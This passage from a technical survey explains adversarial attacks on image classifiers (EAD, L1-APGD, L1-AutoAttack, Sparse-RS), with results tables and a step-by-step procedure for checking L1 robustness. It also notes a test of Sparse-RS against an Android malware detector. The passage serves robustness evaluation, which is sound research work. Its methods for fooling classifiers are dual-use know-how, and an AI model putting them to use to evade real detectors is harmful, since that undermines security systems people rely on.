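EAD runs a faster form of the algorithm, called FISTA, which computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image. With xₖ for the attacked image after k iterations, that point is

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + k/(k + 3) · (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

If a value moves from 0.50 to 0.54 when k = 9, the next gradient step starts from 0.54 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.57. On convex problems, no method that uses only gradients has a better convergence rate than FISTA. That guarantee does not apply here because a neural network's loss is not convex.

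The right value of c differs from image to image. If c is too small, the size terms dominate and the attack fails, while a c that is too large makes the perturbation larger than necessary. EAD starts at 0.001 and makes nine binary-search steps, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Each step runs 1,000 iterations, so one image can take 9,000 gradient computations.

EAD may produce many images that fool the model during its search, and it chooses among them using one of two rules. The elastic-net rule picks the image with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule picks the one with the lowest ‖δ‖₁. At β = 0.001, the elastic-net rule is close to a plain L2 rule, because β‖δ‖₁ is about 0.02 for an average MNIST example, while ‖δ‖₂² is about 4. The L1 rule is better for measuring L1 robustness.

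### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives the average L1 size of the successful perturbations when the target was a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 attack | 22.5 | 13.6 | 232.2 |
| Iterated gradient attack, L1 version | 32.9 | 17.5 | 526.4 |
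| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.4 | 8.2 | 69.5 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.1 | 6.1 | 40.9 |

The iterated gradient attack succeeded on 77% of the ImageNet attempts, and every other success rate in the table was 100%. With the L1 rule, EAD's perturbations were 37% smaller in L1 than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 55% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 82% smaller on ImageNet. They were also more concentrated. On ImageNet, their average L2 size was 1.60, compared with 0.71 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and their largest single change was 0.29, compared with 0.03.

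However, the iterated gradient attack was a weak baseline. It takes the best step for L2 and only rescales it to a chosen L1 length, instead of concentrating on the values with the largest gradients. The L2 version of the same attack found slightly smaller L1 perturbations on both MNIST (30.3) and CIFAR-10 (17.1).

When the attacker could choose the easiest wrong label, EAD needed an average L1 perturbation of 2.6 on CIFAR-10. The usual L1 budget of 12 is more than four times as large, so an undefended network has little chance of withstanding an attack at that budget.

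### Transfer to a distilled network

Defensive distillation, once a standard defence, retrains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier copy produced. A temperature setting controls how soft those probabilities are. In white-box attacks with random targets, EAD fooled distilled networks every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every temperature from 1 to 100.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether examples made on an undefended MNIST network would fool a distilled one. Hardly any did at κ = 0. An example that only just crosses one network's decision boundary often does not cross another's, so a transfer attack needs extra confidence. EAD's success rate peaked at 98.6% with κ = 50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack peaked at 87.4% with κ = 40. The iterated gradient attacks, which have no confidence setting, stayed below 2%.

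EAD transferred better than the Carlini-Wagner attack with perturbations of almost the same size. With the L1 rule and κ = 50, EAD succeeded 98.1% of the time at an average L1 size of 62.0, while the Carlini-Wagner attack's average L1 size was 61.3 at its peak. For the hardest target label, EAD's best rate was 87.0% and the Carlini-Wagner attack's was 30.5%. But these perturbations were more than four times the size that EAD needed to fool the undefended network directly, so the transfer results are weak evidence about the smallest perturbation.

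### Training on L1 and L2 examples together

In another MNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 training images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every image. This produced 9,000 adversarial examples for each attack method, which they added to the training set before retraining the network.

| Examples added | L1 size EAD then needed | L1 size the Carlini-Wagner attack then needed |
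|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 22.5 |
| EAD | 17.0 | 26.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15.5 | 25.0 |
| Both | 16.8 | 27.3 |

They concluded that L1 examples complement L2 examples in training, but the figures support this only weakly. Training on both kinds gave the best result against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but against EAD's L1 perturbations it was no better than training on EAD examples alone. Both attacks still succeeded every time, though they needed slightly larger perturbations. The procedure was also much weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which generates new examples throughout training.

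### The L-infinity-trained MNIST model

Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST model trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked it without the limit. They generated adversarial examples against three undefended networks at once, then tested them on the defended model, using 1,000 test images.

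| Attack | Targeted success | Average L1 size | Untargeted success | Average L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 94.5% | 34.3 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 99.6% | 57.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 99.1% | 78.7 |
| PGD, best budget | 68.5% | 188.3 | 99.9% | 270.5 |

PGD needed L-infinity budgets of 0.6 and 0.8 for these results, and its noise was plainly visible. EAD's examples looked cleaner, even though its largest single changes were close to 1. Sharma and Chen therefore argued that L-infinity alone is a poor measure of visible distortion.

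Their result shows that the training gave little protection against a different kind of perturbation. It does not contradict the model's published robustness, since changes close to 1 are more than three times the size the model had trained against. Sharma and Chen also tried raising the L-infinity training budget, but when they retrained the model with budgets of 0.4 or more, its accuracy on clean images dropped to about 11%, roughly the same as guessing.

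The size of β mattered most at low confidence. In targeted attacks with κ = 10, increasing β from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised the success rate from 1.4% to 27.4%. With κ = 50, the success rate stayed between 98% and 99%.

### Settings, and how to recognise a poor run

An evaluator measuring L1 robustness should set κ to 0, since higher confidence enlarges the perturbation. The best β has to be found by testing. With the L1 rule on CIFAR-10, the average L1 size fell from 11.0 at β = 0.00001 to 6.1 at 0.001 and 5.2 at 0.005, then rose to 6.6 at 0.05, where the threshold step shrinks the pixel changes too much. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their main results, which gave perturbations about a fifth larger than the best value they tried. It is safer to run several values of β and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

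A success rate below 100% is the clearest sign of a poor run. EAD doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so a failure usually means that the search went wrong, not that the image is robust. Average perturbation sizes can hide failures because they usually cover only the successes. On ImageNet, a one-step L1 attack had an average L1 size of 61, smaller than EAD's 69.5 with the elastic-net rule, but it succeeded only 1% of the time. Counting each failure as infinitely large and reporting the median avoids this problem. A run is also suspect if the L1 size barely changes with β or keeps falling as iterations increase.

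EAD's performance also depends on its implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. On CIFAR-10, EAD scored 70% in the Foolbox library and 53.3% in the ART library, where it failed on about 15% of images even with no limit on perturbation size. The ART version made about five backward passes for every forward pass, compared with one in Foolbox, which probably left it fewer useful updates. EAD's original settings allow about nine times as many passes as this test did, so the limit may explain part of its low score.

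### Later attacks and EAD's present use

Several later attacks avoid EAD's slow search over c. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves to it while staying close to the original image, and repeats. FAB needs no step size, and multiplying all the model's scores by a constant does not affect it. At fixed L1 budgets it beat EAD on average, and in one case the model's accuracy was 58 percentage points higher under EAD than under the best attack. The Brendel-Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), moves along the boundary, where gradients tend to be more reliable. ALMA, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), adjusts the weight on fooling the model as it runs. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks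 through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, which reduces its perturbation budget slightly whenever the current image fools the model and increases it slightly otherwise.

In tests by Cinà and colleagues, EAD came fifth among L1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. PDPGD, which also uses a shrink-and-threshold step, led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%. On ImageNet, EAD's score was much closer to the leader's, at 90.7% against 98%, and it took 78 seconds compared with 1,086 for the leading attack.

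Researchers now use EAD mainly as a baseline, and *σ-zero* (2024) even includes it in comparisons of L0 attacks. L1 evaluations in 2026 have relied on other methods. Shirian and colleagues mention EAD only as earlier work, and *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, uses L1-APGD, a fixed-budget attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues left EAD out of the pool from which they built combined attacks. Their largest L1 combination uses three quarters of its 12,000 passes on a version of APGD that searches for the smallest perturbation, and the rest on PDPGD and FMN. EAD can still be a useful extra check that takes little compute, because a smaller perturbation is valid whichever attack finds it, but an L1 robustness figure based on EAD alone is probably too high.

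## Measuring L1 robustness within a fixed budget: L1-APGD and L1-AutoAttack

EAD looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, whereas many evaluations only test whether an attack succeeds within a budget such as 12. PGD is the usual tool for this, but until 2021 its L1 versions were weaker than EAD and other attacks that minimise the perturbation. Croce and Hein traced much of this weakness to how those versions handled the box constraint. They built L1-APGD, a stronger form of PGD, and L1-AutoAttack, which combines L1-APGD with other attacks. Evaluations in 2026 still use both.

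### Why ordinary PGD struggles under L1

At each iteration, PGD takes the step that would raise the loss most for its size if the loss were linear. Under L1, as with the linear classifier, that step changes only the value with the largest gradient. An attack that starts from the original image and runs for 100 iterations can therefore change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Tramèr and Boneh dealt with this in 2019 by spreading each step over more values. Their attack, SLIDE ("sparse L1 descent"), picks the values with the largest gradients, by default the top 1%, and moves each by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the gradient is (0.9, −0.5, 0.1, 0.05) and the attack uses two values, a step of total size 1 is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). SLIDE also skips any value at the edge of the box that the step would push outside. On undefended networks, it raised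 the loss far more than the one-value step did. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, SLIDE and the slower EAD both left accuracy at 66.6% with a budget of 7.84.

The 1% default is only a rule of thumb. Croce and Hein tried five settings between 0.1% and 10% on twelve CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 12. The default was best on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A bad choice can make a model look much more robust than it is. One model's accuracy was 19.7% at the default setting, but 41.4% at 0.1% and 64.4% at 10%. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that L1-AutoAttack finds perturbations, spread over many values, that SLIDE misses.

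### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

After each step, PGD moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. Under L1, that image must lie within the budget and inside the box. SLIDE and a similar attack by Maini, Wong and Kolter projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the result to the box. This always gives an allowed image, but it can leave much of the budget unused.

Suppose an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), and an attack proposes a change of (1.0, 0.6) with a budget of 0.5. Projecting onto an L1 ball means subtracting the same amount λ from the size of every change, without going below zero. Here λ = 0.55, because (1.0 − 0.55) + (0.6 − 0.55) = 0.5, and the projected change is (0.45, 0.05). But the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.05), which uses 0.15 of the budget and leaves 0.35 unused.

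The exact projection applies both limits at once. With vᵢ for the proposed change to value i and roomᵢ for the distance it can move in that direction before leaving the box:

size of the new change to value i = max(0, min(|vᵢ| − λ, roomᵢ))

Each change keeps the sign of vᵢ. If the changes fit the budget at λ = 0, then λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is the value at which their sizes add up to exactly the budget. In the example, λ is 0.2 because min(0.8, 0.1) + min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.5, which is the whole budget. The new change is (0.1, 0.4).

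Clipping first and then projecting does not give the right answer either. The result, (0.05, 0.45), uses the full 0.5 but is 0.96 from the proposed point in L2 distance, compared with 0.92 for the exact projection.

Finding λ takes little computation. As λ rises, the total falls along straight segments, and its slope can change only where λ equals some |vᵢ| or |vᵢ| − roomᵢ. In the example, these points are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The total stays at 0.6 until λ reaches 0.1 and then falls one for one, so it reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.2. For an image with d values, a program sorts the 2d points and checks them in order until the total matches the budget. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows like d log d, the same as for the L1 ball alone.

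Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than projecting and then clipping. In their simulations, clipping left the most budget unused when steps changed fewer than 50 values, and SLIDE's steps on CIFAR-10 change 31. However, using the exact projection in the two older attacks improved them only slightly, so the projection was not their only problem.

### The steepest step inside the box

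The box also changes which step is steepest. As with a linear classifier, the attacker should move the value with the largest gradient as far as the box allows, then the next, until the budget runs out. In the example above, if both gradients are positive and the first is larger, the first value increases by 0.1 and the second by the remaining 0.4.

Croce and Hein calculated how many values this step changes on average when the image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a budget of 12, it changes about 24.7. Each value can move 0.5 on average before reaching 0 or 1, so the budget covers about 24 full moves. The average is slightly higher than 24 because the step usually moves the last value only part of the way. Croce and Hein also proved a lower bound on this average of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2 for a budget of ε, which is 18.5 for a budget of 12.

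The calculation partly justifies SLIDE, whose 31 values are close to the average, although real images do not have evenly spread values. It also explains why no fixed number can suit every image, since the right number depends on the gradient and on how far each value can move.

### How L1-APGD works

Changing only about 25 values per iteration would make slow progress in 100 iterations, so L1-APGD starts with dense steps and gradually makes them sparser. Each iteration takes a SLIDE-style step, which changes the values with the largest gradients by equal amounts, and then applies the exact projection. The attack automatically adjusts the step size and how many values it changes.

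At first, every step changes 20% of the values, or 614 on CIFAR-10. The step size starts equal to the budget, so with a budget of 12 the first step moves each of those values by about 0.02. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack reaches a checkpoint and looks at the best image so far, meaning the one with the highest loss:

new number of values per step = number of values changed in the best image / 1.5

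The step size then follows from how much this number has fallen since the last checkpoint.

- If the new number is at least 95% of the old one, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, but never goes below a tenth of the budget.
- If it has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step size to the full budget and resumes from the best image.

Suppose the best image differs from the original in 300 values, so steps now change 200. If the best image at the next checkpoint differs in 294 values, steps will change 196, which is 98% of 200, and the step size drops from 12 to 8. If it differs in only 270, steps will change 180, which is 90% of 200, and the step size returns to 12. The step size drops in the first case because a best perturbation that has stopped getting sparser is probably close to its final form and needs finer steps. In the second case, the perturbation is still getting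 sparser, and large steps remain useful because the sparser steps can reach images that the earlier ones could not.

The number of values per step was not tied to the theoretical result, but Croce and Hein observed that it averaged around twice the budget, close to the calculated figure.

L1-APGD also starts its search with a budget larger than the real one. The images with the highest loss tend to lie on edges and corners of the allowed set. These points are hard to find directly but lie well inside a larger L1 ball. The attack spends the first 30% of its iterations with three times the budget, the next 30% with twice the budget and the last 40% with the real one. Only images from this last phase count. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects its result onto the smaller set and continues from there.

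In tests on two CIFAR-10 models, L1-APGD without the larger radii did better with 25 iterations than SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues did with 100. Using the larger radii improved L1-APGD further.

### What L1-AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack was already a standard robustness test for L2 and L-infinity. Its L1 version combines four attacks and uses the same settings for every model.

| Member | What it uses | Effort per image |
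|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD with cross-entropy loss | gradients | 5 random starts of 100 iterations |
| L1-APGD with targeted DLR loss | gradients | 5 random starts of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 restarts of 100 iterations |
| L1-Square Attack | scores only | 5,000 queries |

The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can shrink almost to nothing when a network is very confident, which stalls the attack. The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the gap between two labels' scores by another gap between scores, so multiplying every score by a constant does not change it. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. L1-AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it.

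L1-Square Attack is a random search. It picks two square windows of the image, removes the perturbation from one, and moves the freed budget, plus part of any unused budget, to the other. It keeps the new image only if the margin falls, and it uses smaller windows as the search goes on.

The earlier L2 and L-infinity versions of this attack clip each candidate to the box, which works poorly under L1. The L1 version multiplies the perturbation by three and then applies the exact projection. Because the projection subtracts the same λ from the size of every change, the smallest changes disappear and the largest ones account for most of the budget. With 5,000 queries, the attack beat two other black-box attacks on all twelve models. On one model, it reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 50.3%. The Pointwise Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and restores values to their originals, reduced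 that model's accuracy to only 70.5%.

### Why the combination needs a black-box member

L1-Square Attack is much weaker than L1-APGD on ordinary models, but it is useful when a model's gradients are misleading, as in a network that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng published in 2020. Some layers in that network keep only the largest responses and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which responses are kept and make the scores jump, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

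This network classified 79.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. FAB, which relies on gradients, left accuracy almost unchanged at 78.6%. L1-APGD reduced it to 32.2% with one loss and 33.4% with the other. L1-Square Attack reduced it to 20.2% without using gradients, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The full combination of attacks reduced it to 16.9%.

In the table of results for the individual attacks, adding FAB and L1-Square Attack to the two forms of L1-APGD lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on eleven of the twelve CIFAR-10 models. On the twelfth, the network by Xiao and colleagues, it lowered accuracy from 27.2% to 16.9%. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of model they are testing therefore has good reason to run all four attacks, despite the extra queries.

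Training can also mask a model's gradients unintentionally. Tramèr and Boneh found this in an MNIST network trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Its first layer had learned to respond only to pixel values above about 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, with a value of 0, so the gradient of these responses is zero at the start of the attack. An L1 attacker has enough budget to push several pixels past 0.3, but cannot tell from the gradient which ones to choose. With a budget of 10, SLIDE left the network's accuracy at 66.9%, while the Pointwise Attack reduced it to 15.0%.

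### The comparison of attacks in 2021

Croce and Hein compared their attacks with the strongest L1 attacks of the time on twelve CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images and an L1 perturbation budget of 12. They first limited most white-box attacks to 100 iterations, although EAD ran nine times as many because it searches over c. L1-APGD gave the lowest accuracy on every model except the one by Xiao and colleagues, and on six models it beat the next best attack by more than four points.

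They then allowed much more computation, with ten restarts for SLIDE and the Brendel-Bethge attack, 1,000 iterations for ALMA and 9,000 for EAD. The table gives the remaining accuracy of five of the models, each trained differently.

| Attack | Trained on L1 | Trained on several norms | Trained on L2 | Trained on L-infinity | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.1% | 82.1% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 79.4% |
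| EAD | 63.3% | 50.1% | 33.9% | 26.2% | 34.4% |
| SLIDE | 65.9% | 51.7% | 28.1% | 13.6% | 22.5% |
| ALMA | 61.4% | 49.8% | 32.4% | 13.6% | 75.0% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 59.9% | 47.7% | 24.2% | 10.4% | 59.3% |
| L1-APGD, both losses | 60.3% | 46.5% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 27.2% |
| L1-AutoAttack | 60.3% | 46.5% | 24.0% | 8.3% | 16.9% |

Across all twelve models, accuracy under EAD was 2.6 to 17.9 points higher than under L1-AutoAttack. More iterations didn't reliably help EAD. On the L-infinity model in the table, accuracy was 25.1% with 900 iterations and 26.2% with 9,000. The EAD runs all used β = 0.01, so tuning β might have narrowed the gap. Accuracy under SLIDE was 3.2 to 10.5 points higher than under L1-AutoAttack.

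The Brendel-Bethge attack came closest to matching L1-AutoAttack. On eleven models it was never more than 2.2 points behind, and on the model trained on L1 it was slightly ahead. But it was 42 points behind on the network by Xiao and colleagues. It was also much slower than L1-APGD, taking 149 seconds rather than 27 to run 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, the times were 3,612 and 254 seconds.

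Croce and Hein developed the L1-trained model themselves, using L1-APGD to train it. Its accuracy was 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack, but 59.7% when they counted an image as robust only if it survived all five rival attacks (those in the table plus the Pointwise Attack). They suggest that the model had slightly overfitted to the attack used in training. The difference is small, but it is a reason to evaluate a model with at least one attack that wasn't used to train it.

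### Published robustness, measured again

L1-AutoAttack also showed that several published accuracies were too high. Three models trained against several norms had reported accuracies of 53% to 55% at a budget of 12, but their accuracies under L1-AutoAttack were between 46.5% and 51.9%. Errors of this size change the ranking of similar models but not the overall conclusions.

Two other errors were much larger. A model by Xu and Yang fell from a published 59.6% to 7.6%, and one by Kim, Tack and Hwang fell from 81.2% to 15.1%. Croce and Hein retrained the second model from its developers' code because the original was unavailable, so its two figures do not describe exactly the same network. The published figure should still have raised suspicion, because the retrained network classified only 81.9% of clean images correctly, and an attack that barely lowers accuracy at such a large budget has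 probably failed.

### L1 evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Scionis and colleagues posed the strongest recent challenge to L1-AutoAttack by turning L1-APGD into a search for the smallest perturbation. Their version uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and takes that estimate as the first radius. It then adjusts the radius after each success or failure, as FMN does, while keeping L1-APGD's exact projection and adjustable sparsity. One run therefore gives results for every budget, whereas L1-AutoAttack needs a separate run for each.

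They combined this attack with two others and tested the combination on 20 CIFAR-10 models (perturbation budget 12) and 10 ImageNet models (perturbation budget 40). With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, it matched or beat L1-AutoAttack on 20 of the 30 models. Its largest lead was 2.5 points, on an ImageNet model whose accuracy was 34.5% under L1-AutoAttack and 32.0% under the combination. On the other 10 models, L1-AutoAttack led by at most 0.9 points.

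The 2021 test is thus still close to the best available on these models, and running both attacks gives a better estimate than running either alone. Unlike L1-AutoAttack, the newer combination uses only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot faithfully test a model that masks its gradients.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in their pool had an accuracy of 51.7% at a budget of 12, lower than the 60.3% for Croce and Hein's L1-trained network from 2021, which was not in the pool. On ImageNet, the highest accuracy at a budget of 40 was 40.7%. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, covers only L2 and L-infinity, so it is hard to say which model leads overall.

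Much recent work on L1 robustness aims to resist attacks in several norms at once. *S2O* (2026) uses AutoAttack with an L1 budget of 12 and, for two combinations of budgets, reports the best accuracy so far against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports an L1 accuracy of 28.40% on CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR-10, well above the two earlier methods in its comparison.

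Some current evaluations are still much weaker than L1-AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, runs three attacks for L-infinity but only EAD for L1. Its experiments cover ten L-infinity-trained models. In the 2021 comparison, EAD gave robust accuracies 7.6 to 17.9 points higher than L1-AutoAttack did for the five L-infinity-trained models.

### How much a default run can miss

A single run of L1-APGD often gives a good enough first estimate. Shirian and colleagues tested attacks on 1,000 images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified correctly. With a budget of 4, one run succeeded on 96.2% of the images, compared with 98.5% for the full L1-AutoAttack. In another test on the same network, using five random starts instead of one raised the success rate from 95.6% to 98.1%.

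One run can be much less reliable on larger images. On an ImageNet vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images with a budget of 20. When Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to any single value at 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation that obeys the cap, so it must have missed successful perturbations on at least 15% of the images.

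The number of iterations also matters. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran APGD and FAB for longer than AutoAttack does by default, on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from a subset of ImageNet. Both attacks often found their best result after the default stopping point. The number of iterations needed varied from image to image, and even 500 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on the ImageNet subset were not always enough. A default result can still be correct, because the loss can keep rising long after the model has misclassified the image.

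Liang and colleagues proposed a different kind of solver that reports how far its solution violates the constraints and how close that solution is to a point where no small change would improve it. If the solution isn't close to such a point, the search needs more time, but even if it is, a better perturbation may still exist elsewhere. They also found that different solvers and losses produce perturbations with different sparsity, which is another reason to combine attacks that work in different ways.

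### Running and checking an L1 evaluation

The following procedure applies to an image classifier whose gradients are available.

1. Fix the budget and the scale together. A budget of 12 assumes colour values between 0 and 1, and the same budget is 3,060 on a scale from 0 to 255. Many networks rescale their inputs further. That step should happen inside the model, so that the attack measures the perturbation on the image itself.

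2. Choose the test images before running any attack. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three points, so a smaller difference between two models tested on separate samples means little.

3. Run L1-APGD once with 100 iterations. More attacks can only lower the result. If the model is already less robust than a fully tested alternative on the same images, there is no need to continue.

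4. Run the full L1-AutoAttack and save the result of each member. If L1-Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient attacks fail, treat the result as a sign of masking. The next step is then an attack designed for that particular model, because a standard combination may still greatly overstate its robustness.

5. Double the iterations and the random starts on the images that survived. Repeat until the accuracy stops falling by an amount that matters for the comparison.

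6. Add an attack that works differently, such as Brendel-Bethge or the combination by Scionis and colleagues. This matters most for a model whose developers trained it with L1-APGD. Count an image as robust only if every attack has failed on it.

7. Repeat the test with smaller and larger budgets. Accuracy cannot truly rise as the budget grows, so any rise means that the search failed at the larger budget. Accuracy should also reach zero when the budget is large enough to turn any image into any other.

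8. Save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. It should recompute each L1 distance, confirm that every value lies inside the box and ask the original model for its label. If the images must be ordinary 8-bit files, round them before this check. Rounding can move each changed value by up to 1/510, so a perturbation that changes 300 values could exceed its budget by as much as 0.59.

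9. Report the accuracy on clean images, the budget, the number of test images, and the attacks with their iterations and restarts.

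## Measuring L0 robustness by random search: Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS is a random search that uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. In the early 2020s it was the most successful attack under a limit on the number of changed pixels. L1-APGD can rely on gradients partly because the set of perturbations within an L1 budget is convex, while the set allowed by a pixel limit is not. Sparse-RS remains the black-box member of sparse-AutoAttack.

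### Why a pixel budget defeats gradient attacks

Suppose an attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. For any given 20 pixels, the allowed images form a box with 60 dimensions, one for each colour value, and PGD could search that box in the usual way. But there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the pixels, and the full allowed set is the union of the boxes for all of them. After each gradient step, PGD's projection onto this set keeps only the 20 pixels with the largest changes. If these are always the same pixels, the attack stays in one box and never searches the others.

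The size of each change is a further problem, since a gradient is a poor guide to what happens when a black pixel turns white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the resulting error in the predicted margin:

|true change − predicted change| ≤ λ · C / 2

Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can vary as that one pixel changes. For a colour image, the bound is 1.5λ. If the pixel moved by only 8/255 in each channel, the bound would be about 1,000 times smaller.

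These errors can give the predicted change the wrong sign. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the paper examined the 0.1% of pixels that looked most promising partway through a search. The gradient predicted that changing one of them would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020.

### CornerSearch and PGD0

In 2019, Croce and Hein published two L0 attacks, one that avoids gradients and one that uses them. CornerSearch, the gradient-free attack, begins by testing single pixels. It sets each pixel in turn to the eight corners of the colour cube, the colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack then ranks these changes by how far each one moves the scores towards a wrong label, and combines changes drawn at random from the top N. The probability of drawing the change ranked i is

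P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the first change is 199 times as likely as the last. The attack tries 1,000 combinations of two changes for each label, then 1,000 of three, and so on until it fools the model or reaches its limit.

On one CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch needed to change a median of 2 pixels, compared with 11 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA. SparseFool, which Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, uses gradients to approximate the decision boundary by a flat surface, then looks for a small L1 perturbation that crosses it. This avoids having to choose between sets of pixels, but does not directly minimise the number of pixels changed. SparseFool was about 55 times faster than CornerSearch on images of ImageNet size, where CornerSearch needs 401,408 queries just to test pixels one at a time.

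PGD0 is PGD with a projection onto the L0 ball and the box. Suppose three grey pixels have original values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, a gradient step moves them to 0.9, 1.6 and 0.5, and the attacker may change only one pixel. PGD0 first clips the new values to 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5. For each pixel, it then takes the squared distance between the original and unclipped values and subtracts the squared distance between the clipped and unclipped values. The results are 0.16, 0.13 and 0.09, so PGD0 keeps the change to the first pixel and restores the others, although the gradient step moved the second pixel furthest.

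This projection is exact and fast, but it can't correct a misleading gradient. With a budget of 100 pixels on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and CornerSearch on 64.0%.

### How Sparse-RS searches

Sparse-RS keeps CornerSearch's eight colours but skips the expensive ranking. For a budget of k pixels, it works as follows.

1. Choose k pixels at random, set each to a random corner of the colour cube, and query the model to get the loss.
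2. Restore some of the changed pixels, chosen at random, to their original colours. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random corner colour.
3. Query the model again. If the loss has fallen, keep the swap. Otherwise, return to the previous image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or reaches the query limit.

For untargeted attacks the loss is the margin. For a targeted attack with target label t, Croce and colleagues used cross-entropy:

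loss = −f_t(x) + log Σ exp(f_j(x)), summed over all labels j

The search always uses the whole pixel budget and never tries intermediate colours, because larger changes were expected to fool the model sooner. A pixel keeps its new colour for as long as it stays in the set of changed pixels.

The number of pixels in each swap shrinks during the run, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. One setting, α_init, controls the schedule. With α_init = 0.3 and a limit of 10,000 queries, each swap replaces 15% of the changed pixels at first, 7.5% after 50 queries, 5% after 500, 3% after 2,000 and 1.5% after 8,000. For a budget of 100 pixels, this means 15 pixels per swap at the start and one or two at the end. The schedule scales with the query limit.

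Croce and colleagues tried values of α_init from 0.01 to 1 on an ImageNet network. The success rate stayed close to 100%, falling slightly at the highest values. The attack needed the fewest queries with values between 0.1 and 0.4. Keeping the swap size constant was worse. Small swaps still succeeded but took more queries, while large ones succeeded less often because the attack could not refine a nearly successful set.

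For a feature L0 budget, Sparse-RS treats the image as a greyscale picture with three times as many pixels and sets each chosen value to 0 or 1. Croce and colleagues also tested the method outside images, on a detector of malicious Android apps that used 545,333 yes-or-no features. They let the attack only add features, and only from the app's manifest, so that the app would still work. With 80 or 160 additions, Sparse-RS had a very high success rate, and its lead over attacks that estimate gradients was largest when queries were few.

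### Why keeping only improvements works

Sparse-RS chooses new pixels and colours at random, and it makes progress only because of its rule for accepting swaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a counting example. In an image of 1,024 pixels, 50 are helpful. Changing any of these lowers the margin by the same amount, and changing the others has no effect. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of them are helpful. A random set of 20 contains about one helpful pixel on average.

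Suppose the search swaps one pixel at a time, starting from a set with no helpful pixels. A swap lowers the margin only if it replaces an unhelpful pixel with a helpful one. When the set already contains j helpful pixels, the probability of this is

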